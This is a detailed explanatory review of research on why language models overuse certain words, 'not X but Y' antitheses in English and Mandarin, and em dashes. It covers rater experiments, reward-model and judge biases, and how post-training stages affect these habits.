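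If anything, the experiment with raters gave evidence against the hypothesis. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the words and one with none. In 607 usable ratings of these pairs, participants slightly preferred the version without the words, but not significantly (p = 0.174). When the abstract with the words used "delve" in its first sentence, about 58% chose the other one. For the remaining pairs, participants slightly preferred the version with the words, but this difference was not significant either.

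Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT. They also blame the method, which required ChatGPT to put "surpasses" or "delving" into abstracts where the words didn't belong. That would make those abstracts worse whatever people think of the words.

### Do people prefer text with the overused words?

The second study avoided both problems. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B each continue the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, and looked for words that the tuned version used more. These are rates per million words:

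| Word | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The list includes 28 of 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI. It also includes some words by chance, such as "radar". A few abstracts in the sample were about radar, and only the tuned model used the word in its continuations. A rate of 0.6 per million in text of this length means about one occurrence, so the largest increases depend on a single use of a word in the base model's output.

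To make pairs for the experiment, Juzek and Ward had Llama's tuned version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They discarded abstracts shorter than 90 or longer than 110 words, and any that contained one of the 21 words from the first study. Each remaining abstract got a score, which added up, for every word *w* in it,

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{1000}\cdot\frac{\text{rate}_{\text{tuned}}(w) - \text{rate}_{\text{base}}(w)}{\text{rate}_{\text{base}}(w)}\times 100$$

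A word that the tuned model uses eleven times as often as the base model adds 1 to the score, and a word that both use equally often adds nothing. For each set of keywords, the researchers paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, at nearly the same length. The model had written both versions freely, so no words had to be forced into them.

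They recruited 400 people online, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in those regions. Each person saw 20 of the pairs, along with checks on attention and English. They excluded 158 people who failed the attention checks and 29 others who finished too few items or answered too fast. That left 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair.

Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts. It gives the same 52.4%, but they tested that figure against zero instead of 50%, the result expected if people had no preference. The figure is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, short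 of the usual threshold of about two. The preference may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than they claim.

These raters, however, seemed to avoid "nuanced", the word with the largest increase between base and tuned Llama. When the high-scoring abstract in a pair contained it, only 46.6% of choices favoured that abstract, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The raters may have come to associate the word with AI, as participants in the first experiment perhaps did with "delve". The second experiment didn't test "delve" because the researchers had removed every abstract containing it.

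A preference of 52.4% is also small compared with the overuse it would have to explain. At the optimum described in the previous section, which is also DPO's target, this preference would multiply the odds of a feature by about 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 6.8 at β = 0.05. Tuned Llama used "underscore" 29 times as often as its base version, which would require a β of about 0.03. The true gap is probably larger, because the 52.4% is for abstracts that contained several such words, and the preference for any one of them must be smaller. Human preference may have contributed to the overuse, but much of it may come from another source, such as the example answers in fine-tuning.

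The pairs could also have differed in ways the score doesn't measure. Juzek and Ward mention antithesis as one possibility, though they saw no such pattern when they read the pairs.

### Did annotators pass on their own English?

In April 2024, the Guardian's technology columnist offered a simpler explanation in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Hern, 2024). He argued that companies outsource feedback work to low-wage English-speaking countries, that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that the workers passed the word on. He said the workers wrote example answers as well as rating answers, so part of his explanation is that the model copied their writing. Juzek and Ward's experiments tested only whether people choose answers with such words, so they address only the part about ratings.

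The column gives no count of "delve" in Nigerian English. The only worker it mentions, Mophat Okinyi, moderated content for ChatGPT in Nairobi, which is a different job in a different country. Other reporting supports the premise that African workers train language models. Tech Policy Press' *How AI hype masks the exploitation of African workers* describes a year-long investigation whose reporters spoke to such workers in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya. But they are only part of the workforce. In The Guardian Weekly's *The write stuff* (2024), an annotator describes writing text for models alongside novelists, academics and freelance journalists. Nobody can tell how much influence Nigerian workers had without knowing how much of each model's data they wrote.

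The best-known Nigerian objection came on Twitter, after the investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of bad writing. In a blog post also titled *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Willison inferred from the dispute that formal Nigerian writing has a slightly different vocabulary. That makes Hern's premise more plausible, but complaints on social media don't measure how often Nigerians use a word, and even if a word is common in Nigeria, that may not be why ChatGPT uses it. Hern himself foresaw the harm behind the objection, which is that if chatbots sound like African writers, readers will start to mistake African writers for chatbots.

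In their first study, Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and found no sign that any variety used them especially often. This is weak evidence against Hern's claim, because most of the national collections contain only about a million words. At Wikipedia's rate, a collection of that size would contain about three instances of "delve" in all its forms. If Nigerians used the word twice as often, there would be about six, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. Settling the question would take a much larger collection of Nigerian business writing from before late 2022.

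The change between OpenAI's models is also hard to reconcile with Hern's explanation. "Delves" fell from 183 per million words in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts to 23 in GPT-4o mini's, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. A dialect would not change that fast. OpenAI might have hired different people or suppressed "delve" after the publicity, or raters might have turned against it, but the words that models favour now would still need a separate explanation.

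Two related studies suggest that models favour a way of writing more than particular words. One of them, *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (Galpin, Anderson and Juzek, 2025), compared how often 32 words associated with AI, and up to five synonyms of each, appeared in PubMed abstracts from 2020 and 2024. In most groups, the synonyms became more common together, although "important" declined. If "crucial" had merely replaced "essential", "essential" should have become rarer. A dialect would more likely affect which synonym a writer picks than how often the writer stresses that something matters. Because the study counted words in published abstracts, it shows the models' habits only through the people who used them.

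The other study, by Juzek, compared GPT-4.1's writing with human text in 34 languages. According to the Korean study, verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the words the model overused in 24 of them. Nigerian English can't directly explain a habit in so many languages, but it could do so indirectly, because developers probably tune their models mostly on English examples and the preference may carry over into other languages.

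Juzek and Ward offer two explanations other than dialect. Almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and raters tend to be young, so models may have picked up this change in the language. Or raters from any country who skim unfamiliar text may take words like "intricate" as a sign of quality. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because nearly all the participants were young adults from the Global South and none were from Britain or the United States.

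## What preference data, reward models and model judges favour: tests on "not X but Y"

Juzek and Ward tested what people choose, but machines do much of the scoring in post-training. Two studies from October 2026 tested how both people and machines score antithesis. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied "rather than" in English research papers, and *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Both found reward models that score the device higher than plainer wording, but their results differ on whether SFT and DPO make a model use it more.

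### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 4,744 papers from 2019 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of natural language processing research, with 1,821 papers from January to September 2026 in the same conference style. "Rather than" rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words. The share of papers containing the phrase rose from 36% to 94%, and the average 2026 paper used it eight times. One 2026 paper used it 69 times, about once every 170 words, while no 2019 paper used it more than 12 times.

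Two phrases with the same function became less common, with "instead of" falling from 0.165 to 0.105 uses per 1,000 words and "as opposed to" from 0.025 to 0.007. But the three phrases together became more than three times as common, so authors did more than replace one phrase with another.

The Claude Opus 5.5 papers described earlier come from a larger experiment in which models wrote papers from real titles and abstracts. The instructions set a length of about 6,400 words and contained no antithesis. Three OpenAI models wrote 400 papers each. Three Claude models and three versions of Tülu 3 8B, the Allen Institute's open model, wrote 100 each, of which 91 were usable for every model. The table gives uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

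| Writer | From 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 0.04 | 0.21 |

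GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" in every paper they wrote. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it about as rarely as people did in 2019 papers, so whatever causes the habit seems to have entered OpenAI's models after GPT-4o. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because GPT-4o's papers averaged under 1,500 words and "rather than" is only one form of antithesis. GPT-4o and Tülu 3 used the phrase more when they worked from 2026 abstracts, probably because those abstracts already contain it.

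Each model also revised its draft after a critical review by GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Sol then used "rather than" more often (1.98 uses per 1,000 words, up from 1.62, on the 2019 abstracts). GPT-6 Sol used it slightly less often but raised its rate of "X, not Y" from 1.23 to 1.77, so their combined rate rose from 3.21 to 3.61. GPT-6 Sol appears to have replaced one phrase with another. For Claude, at least, such replacements rarely happened within a sentence. Of 158 sentences from which the three Claude models removed "rather than", only 29 gained another antithesis in its place. Most of the new antitheses came in new sentences.

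Human authors did not edit the phrase out either. Across 793 papers with more than one arXiv version, its rate rose from 0.921 in the first version to 0.988 in the latest, although the rate fell in about as many papers as it rose.

### Which uses annoy readers

Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of "rather than", each with the sentences around it, and marked the ones that annoyed them. They couldn't see which set of papers a use came from. The test wasn't completely blind, because they could tell the date of a passage about recent language models from its content, and both expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more.

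The first reader marked 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses as annoying. The second marked none of the 2019 uses and 8.3% of the 2026 ones. Ninety-one uses annoyed the first reader and 66 annoyed the second, but only 19 annoyed both.

Even a low rate per use adds up over a paper. If each use annoys a reader with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a paper with *k* uses contains at least one annoying use is

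$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* at 11.5%, a paper with eight uses has a 62% chance of containing at least one that annoys the reader. Most papers have fewer than eight. Using the actual distribution of uses per paper, the researchers estimate that 51% of 2026 papers contain a use that annoys the first reader and 42% contain one that annoys the second. For 2019 papers, the figure is about 1% or less.

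GPT-6 Sol then rated how favourably the author of each passage presented the accepted and rejected alternatives, on a scale from −2 to +2. The accepted alternative averaged 2.21 points above the rejected one in uses that annoyed the first reader, and 0.86 points above it in uses that reader found legitimate. For the second reader, the gaps were 1.62 and 0.94. One loaded example is "meaningful signals rather than artifacts", which praises the first alternative and disparages the second.

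A second type of annoying use is the disavowal, in which authors say they are not making a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Two models classified uses from a separate set of papers and found no disavowals among 40 uses from 2019, 19 among 179 from 2026, and 19 among 67 written by GPT-5.6 Sol. In that set, 52% of the disavowals and 9% of the other uses annoyed the first reader, and 21% and 5% annoyed the second reader.

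Disavowals also became more common when models revised their drafts. Their share of uses rose from 10.6% to 22.7% in Claude's papers and from 6% to 26% in GPT-6 Sol's. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest this happened because the reviewer had often criticised overclaiming and a disavowal is an easy way to respond, but they did not test this explanation.

### People and models as raters

In *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026), Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, says it is plausible that human reviewers gave high marks to "it's not X; it's Y". Oremus adds that the construction seems nuanced, as if the model had moved from a poor description to a better one.

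Zamaraeva and colleagues checked this against public preference data. The table extends the earlier comparison of "rather than" in HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback to all four datasets and four more patterns. A ratio above 1 means the pattern raised an answer's odds of winning, with length held fixed.

| Pattern | HelpSteer2 (people judged) | HelpSteer3 (people judged) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 judged) | Tülu 3 mixture (GPT-4o judged) |
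|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |

All ten ratios from human raters are above 1, though the smallest could be noise. Six of the ten from model judges are below 1. The one pattern that wins more often in all four datasets is "not only X but Y", which keeps X and adds to it. The preference for forms that reject X seems more likely to come from people than from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The amplification formula given earlier would turn a ratio of 1.24 into a factor of about 8.6 at β = 0.1.

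The comparison is weak because people and models rated different pairs of answers to different prompts. The judges are also old models. GPT-4o hardly used "rather than" in the papers it wrote, and judges from 2026 may have different preferences.

### What an instruction to be honest does

UltraFeedback also allowed an experiment, because it added a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, to the instructions for each of its 256,000 answers. A difference in style between answers given different principles is therefore an effect of the instruction.

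Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34%, "rather than" by 15% and "instead of" by 13%. It lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. The effect on "rather than" is small. If 10% of answers contained it under the helpfulness instruction, about 11.3% would under the honesty instruction.

Zamaraeva and colleagues explain "not X but Y" as a result of training models to be helpful, honest and careful about what they know. An easy way for a model to look careful is to name a cruder or stronger claim and reject it. Raters reward this because it seems careful in a single answer, and it becomes a problem only when it recurs throughout a paper.

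One result in the same experiment fits this less well. Some prompts asked the model to state a confidence level, the most direct request for calibration in the set. This instruction raised none of the four forms, and the estimates for all four are below 1. Perhaps a model that can write "80% sure" does not need to show caution in another way. The explanation remains a conjecture, as the researchers say, because the models date from 2023 and an instruction in a prompt differs from a training objective.

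### The same sentence with and without the clause

Preference pairs differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of the contrasting clause, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from real papers and scored three versions of each with four public reward models from Skywork, a Chinese developer. In an invented example, the original is "We train one layer rather than the whole network". The second version drops the clause, leaving "We train one layer". The third replaces the clause with a phrase of the same length that makes no contrast, such as "We train one layer on a single graphics card".

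The table gives the average number of points by which the original beat each of the other versions.

| Reward model | Against the shortened sentence | Against the equal-length replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.13 |

More than half of the advantage disappears when the replacement has the same length, so these models mostly reward extra text, a bias researchers have documented for whole answers. Between 30% and 46% of the advantage remains, and differences in tone don't account for it. Among the 90 sentences from 2019 papers, the remaining advantage was clear for only two of the four models.

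Three of the four reward models also gave a larger bonus to clauses that annoyed the first reader than to clauses that reader found legitimate, again with length held fixed. The second reader's labels showed no such difference.

All four models come from one developer, and the researchers tried only one replacement clause per sentence. A "rather than" clause may contain more relevant information than the filler that replaced it. Even so, a model trained against a scorer like these would score higher by adding such clauses.

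### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

Peng and colleagues asked when a writer needs "not X but Y". They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and compared the answers with human texts, including medical forum replies, exam solutions and student essays. The rates are per 10,000 Chinese characters, averaged over four kinds of task.

| Writer | Rate | Times the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.68 | 9.2 |
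| Qwen3.8 Flash | 6.75 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.59 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.41 | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2.38 | 2.5 |
| People | 0.94 | 1 |

The human rate is based on 38 uses in about 400,000 characters, and the people were answering different questions, so the multiples are approximate. Gemini overuses the device here too, although The Economist found less of it in Gemini's English news writing.

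The researchers then sorted 307 of the models' uses with a decision tree. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a speaker should say what is relevant and no more than the exchange requires. The tree first looks for defects, such as rejecting something true or attributing to somebody a view they don't hold. A use without defects has to pass three further tests:

1. X and Y must form a recognisable rejection and replacement.
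2. Something in the context must give a reason to reject X.
3. The correction must add something that the text hasn't already settled.

A use that passes all three tests is substantive, and one that fails any of them is optional. Suppose an answer tells a user that the bottleneck is "not the CPU, but disk I/O". The sentence is substantive if the user has said that a faster CPU didn't help. The sentence fails the second test if nobody has mentioned the CPU, and the third if the answer has already ruled the CPU out.

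Of the 307 uses, 45.9% were substantive, 52.8% were optional, meaning the answer didn't need them, and 1.3% were defective. Of the optional uses, 74 had no reason in the context, 86 repeated a correction already made, and 2 set up an X and Y that didn't properly contrast. The repeats mostly came near the end of an answer, at a median of 86% of the way through, where models tend to sum up.

Among 33 human uses, 63.6% were substantive and 33.3% optional. Peng and colleagues conclude that models introduce more alternatives that nobody had in mind. Models did this in 24.1% of their uses and humans in 12.1%, but that is only four human uses, so the difference could be chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses and people audited its labels, while Codex, OpenAI's coding system, labelled the human uses without an audit. Two people with linguistic training independently sorted 100 cases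 and agreed on 77. They would have agreed on about half by chance, because the sample was split almost evenly between two labels.

### A sentence about Messi

One case in the study is a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title. The model wrote that the title came "not because he finally won" but because he had traded more than twenty years for a complete redemption. The sentence contains no false claim and doesn't misrepresent what anyone said, so it passes the checks for defects. It also passes the first test, because it has a recognisable X and Y. It fails the second because nobody had reduced the title to the fact of winning, and the model introduced that idea only to reject it. Peng and colleagues add that winning the final is exactly what the title is.

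They compared this with a swimmer's victory speech, in which the swimmer remembers the early mornings of past years, not the moment of touching the wall. The contrast is substantive because a new champion would naturally recall the finish, and the swimmer's history of injury gives a reason to set it aside.

A model judge preferred the original Messi answer to an edited version. Its explanation described the sentence as "slightly odd logically" but also as smooth and passionate. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, the original scored 0.75 against a version with the order reversed and 0.625 against one without the rejected alternative. The swimmer's sentence scored 0.75 in both comparisons.

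### How the evaluators scored the wording

Robbins gives close English parallels to the two edits in *Metannoying*, which discusses teaching gifted children. Robbins starts from a typical chatbot sentence, "Enrichment didn't move students forward; it moved them sideways". The reversed form is "Enrichment moved students sideways, not forward", and the plain form is "Enrichment moved students sideways". Robbins likes the chatbot's version least and the plain form best, because there the writer trusts the reader to supply the opposite.

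Peng and colleagues had five public reward models score such versions of the Mandarin answers. The table shows how often the original scored higher, leaving out ties. It covers only pairs that a separate model had given identical marks for general quality, with 57 to 71 pairs per cell.

| Reward model | Original beats "Y, not X" | Original beats Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
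| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

The paper's main finding, that three of the five reward models favour the construction, comes from the first column. But "Y, not X" is also an antithesis, so that column only measures a preference for putting the rejected alternative first. The second column compares antithesis with plain statement. There, FsfairX, Skywork and ArmoRM favour the original by more than two to one, and the other two models are close to neutral. Only FsfairX and Skywork favour it in both columns. The plain version is also shorter, and this study had no equal-length replacement, so some of the preference in the second column may be for length. One of the Skywork models appears in both studies, and it favoured the construction in both Mandarin and English.

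The same pattern held when the tree had classified the correction as unnecessary. In those cases, FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias preferred the original order in 68–77% of untied comparisons.

Two model judges compared whole answers, and the study converted their verdicts to a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie and 0.75 is a slight preference for the original over the plain version. When nothing in the context called for the correction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original an average score of 0.630, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.519.

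Neither judge's scores depended much on whether the context called for the device. The average score for substantive uses differed from the score for uses without a reason by at most 0.005. A judge sensitive to context should have favoured keeping a needed correction more strongly than an unneeded one. Errors in the labels would shrink any real difference, but they are unlikely to shrink a large one to almost nothing.

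These judges seem more favourable to "not X but Y" than the GPT-4 and GPT-4o raters in the English data. The test designs differ too much to show that newer judges are more favourable to it in general, but the possibility matters because developers now use newer judges.

### Do SFT and DPO add the device?

Peng and colleagues also ran the 1,061 prompts through 12 versions of five open model families and reported how uses per 10,000 characters changed from one stage to the next.

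| Family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | – |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | – |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | – |

All seven changes are increases. Zamaraeva and colleagues, who tested the same SFT and DPO stages of Tülu 3 8B, found no sign that either DPO or the later reinforcement learning makes the model use "rather than" more often. On the 2026 abstracts, the rate of "rather than" fell by half between SFT and DPO.

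The disagreement is smaller than it appears, since both studies found the construction rare in open models. An increase of 0.154 is one extra use in about 65,000 characters, while the five commercial models ranged from 1.10 to 3.13 on the same measure. Ten of the twelve open versions used the construction less than about half as often as people did, so SFT and DPO only slightly raised a very low rate.

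Differences in study design could explain the rest. The studies counted different phrases, and in the English table for the Tülu 3 preference pairs, the ratio is 1.09 for "rather than" and 0.81 for "not X but Y". Based on those figures, DPO should have made "not X but Y" rarer, but its Mandarin counterpart became more common, so the English ratios don't carry over directly. Chinese answers make up little of this data, and only 86 of the 271,958 chosen answers contain the Mandarin construction, compared with 75 of the rejected ones.

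The task also differed, since research papers give a model fewer occasions for rhetorical flourishes than speeches and sports commentary, which were among the Chinese prompts. Tülu 3's papers were also too few and too short to show much. Its 100 drafts per stage contained 23 uses after SFT, 21 after DPO and 26 at the end. With counts this low, a real increase of a third could easily go unnoticed.

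Answer length is a more serious problem for the Mandarin result. Peng and colleagues kept answers that had run into the length limit, and a base model that rambles or repeats itself adds characters without adding antitheses, which lowers its rate. Without the cut-off answers, OLMo 2's rate falls from base to SFT instead of rising. Much of MiMo's increase comes from repeated uses within a few answers. Length also explains why chosen answers contain the construction more often than rejected ones, by 14.7% in the Tülu 3 data and 26.5% in OLMo 2's. After the researchers adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, neither measurably different from 1.

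So the public pairs show no preference for the Mandarin device, and the DPO increase, if real, must have come from somewhere else. Running the same model versions on matched prompts in both languages and counting both constructions would show whether language or task is responsible. As a stronger test, Peng and colleagues propose retraining a model from the same SFT version several times and changing only the preference pairs that contain the construction.

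Neither study can examine the models that have the habit most strongly. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that it comes from the commercial models' preference data and training objectives, which nobody outside the companies can inspect. Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behaviour at OpenAI, acknowledged to Oremus that ChatGPT uses the device too often and said that the company was working on it.

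### Explanations outside preference training

Boggia thinks preference tuning is probably the decisive cause and calls the other suggested source, promotional prose in the training text, plausible but unmeasured. Three Claude models used "not X but Y" 26.4 times per 10,000 words when asked for promotional text, but the study has no human promotional text for comparison. The models used it even more often in speeches.

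Promotional prose alone does not seem to explain the habit, because base models in the Mandarin data showed less of it than their tuned versions in all five families. Models from 2024 were also trained on plenty of landing pages, yet GPT-4o wrote research papers with hardly any "rather than" or "X, not Y". That second test is imperfect, since advertising copy favours a different form, such as "This is not a course. It is a journey". Promotional prose could still have supplied the phrase that later training strengthened.

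Another possible explanation for the habit is that a model produces text from left to right and can't take a word back, so it might have to correct itself on the page, as in "good, indeed excellent". Boggia thinks this constraint is an amplifier at most, because a trained model usually produces the right word the first time. On this view, it leaves visible a habit that a human writer would edit out.

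The revision experiment bears only loosely on this. Most models kept or increased their antitheses on a second pass, but the prompt told them to respond to the reviewer's criticism of substance and ignore cosmetic points, so they had no particular reason to tidy their style. Boggia's results in Italian are clearer. A one-line instruction cut antitheses by between half and nearly three quarters, so writing from left to right doesn't force a model to use them.

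Several experts gave Oremus a related explanation, that models use antithesis because it is less risky. In this account, "not just" is a more likely and safer continuation after "This is" than any direct description. The model can then give the obvious description, reject it, and end with a livelier one. This is somewhat plausible for "it's not just X, it's Y", but it fits "X rather than Y" and "X, not Y" poorly, because there the model gives the direct description before the rejected alternative. Those two forms grew most in research papers.

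Robbins looks for the cause of "not X but Y" in how models represent words. In a vector model of meaning, a program turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that occur around it. "Hot" and "cold" occur in nearly identical sentences, so their lists are similar, and the model has no direct measure of whether they are opposites. Robbins suggests that a language model therefore writes out a contrast that it can't compute internally.

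That limitation applies to older systems that give each word one fixed list of numbers. Current models recompute the list at every layer from the surrounding text, and Robbins concedes in a footnote that research has found they can tell synonyms from antonyms in their intermediate layers. Robbins argues that the habit persists because the models still rely on explicit wording, but offers no experiment. If that were the cause, better models should need the construction less, yet OpenAI's models from 2026 use "rather than" around twenty times as often as GPT-4o did on the same 2019 abstracts. Many antitheses also don't involve opposites, such as those that contrast winning a title with redeeming a career.

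Explanations based on left-to-right writing, safe next words and word vectors apply to nearly every language model, including GPT-4o, Tülu 3 and the open base models, which seldom use "not X but Y". They might explain why the construction is easy for a model to produce, but a difference between models has to explain why only some use it so often.

The Cybernetic Forests essay suggests that training with verifiable rewards may cause the overuse of antithesis, and this training does differ between models. The timing fits, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol reason before they answer and GPT-4o does not, but these models also differ in many other ways. In the essay's example, two friends work out which day they saw a strange dog by rejecting Thursday, then Wednesday, before they settle on Friday. Those days were real guesses, whereas the Messi sentence rejects something nobody had guessed. Tülu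 3 barely used antithesis at any stage, so a better test would compare a model that overuses it before and after this training. No developer has released such a model with its intermediate versions.

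## The em dash: rates by developer and the competing accounts

The em dash is easier to study than antithesis because it is a single character that any program can count. People have proposed many explanations for models' use of it, including one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### When the habit appeared

The blogger Goedecke writes in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022, did not overuse em dashes. He says GPT-4o, from 2024, used about ten times as many, and GPT-4.1 used even more. He gives no counts for the tenfold rise. Freeburg later measured GPT-4o at 4.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so if the rise was tenfold, GPT-3.5 used about 0.4.

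Widespread complaints followed in 2025. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Em Dash* describes how a Reddit user accused Bryan Vance, a journalist in Portland, Oregon, who writes a newsletter about grocery deals, of using ChatGPT because his listings contained em dashes. Vance had typed them himself. By then some younger people called the mark the "ChatGPT hyphen". ChatGPT users also complained on Reddit and OpenAI's forum that it kept inserting dashes after they had told it to stop.

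People still take em dashes as a sign of AI writing, even though models' overuse of them has passed its peak. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that in May 2026 social media users accused Nike of using AI in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The post contained an em dash, but also the words "This isn't just history", and that antithesis may have given readers as much reason for suspicion.

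People notice em dashes partly because keyboards make them hard to type. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), a study of congressional press releases, points out that standard keyboards have no em-dash key, so people need a shortcut or autocorrect to type one, while a model can produce it as easily as any other token. An em dash that would go unnoticed in a novel therefore stands out in an email.

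### Freeburg's counts

The most detailed comparison of developers is by Freeburg, an independent researcher, who ran it in February and March 2026. The plain prompt was "Write a 1000-word essay about" one of ten everyday topics. A second version also told the model to write "in flowing prose paragraphs only" and to use no markdown formatting, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. Each model wrote about 10,000 words under each prompt, with the provider's default settings and no other instructions. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words under both prompts. The last column counts headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists under the plain prompt, also per 1,000 words.

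| Model | Em dashes, plain prompt | Em dashes, prose prompt | Markdown features, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
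| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Freeburg then tested four of the models again and added a third prompt, which also said "Do not use em dashes".

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
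| Prose | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Prose, with em dashes forbidden | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two prompts are the same in both tests, so comparing the tables shows how much the rates vary by chance. DeepSeek V3's rate rose by a quarter between the tests, and GPT-5.4's fell by almost half. The difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the first table is therefore too small to mean much, while the difference between GPT-4.1 and Llama is far too large to be chance. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the least reliable because the model wrote on only three topics under each prompt, and its rate of 3.53 comes from about eleven dashes.

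The table may also understate how often Google's models interrupt their sentences with dashes, because Freeburg counted only em dashes. Freeburg checked Llama's essays for substitutes but reports no such check for Gemini's. In a small comparison, Keleher's *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from* also counted en dashes, the slightly shorter mark that British publishers often use for the same purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 17 en dashes with spaces around them and no em dashes.

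Keleher calls this analysis superficial, but its results agree with Freeburg's where the two overlap. GPT-4.1 used dashes about three times as often as GPT-4o in Keleher's count and 2.6 times as often in Freeburg's. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate in Keleher's count. GPT-5 used dashes about two thirds as often as o3, and GPT-5.5 about a third as often.

### What the gaps between developers imply

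Developers train on much the same web text, so a range from 0 to more than 10 em dashes per 1,000 words must come mostly from what each developer adds to that text or does afterwards. This fits Freeburg's view that "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) determines how strongly models show a weak tendency found in the training text. The paper uses the term loosely, to cover example answers, data selection and default settings too, so its conclusion amounts to the well-supported claim that post-training and other choices by the developer matter.

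The evidence for the weak tendency is thinner. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four dashes in its essays, a rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words, and the tuned version wrote none. If both versions used the dash at the same rate, all four would still appear in the base version's text about one time in twenty. The tuned version's rate seems to be close to zero, because it also wrote none in the main test. But any model that has learned from human prose should write a few dashes, and 0.49 is only about a seventh of the average in Freeburg's human essays. The result is therefore poor evidence that the training text makes models use dashes unusually often.

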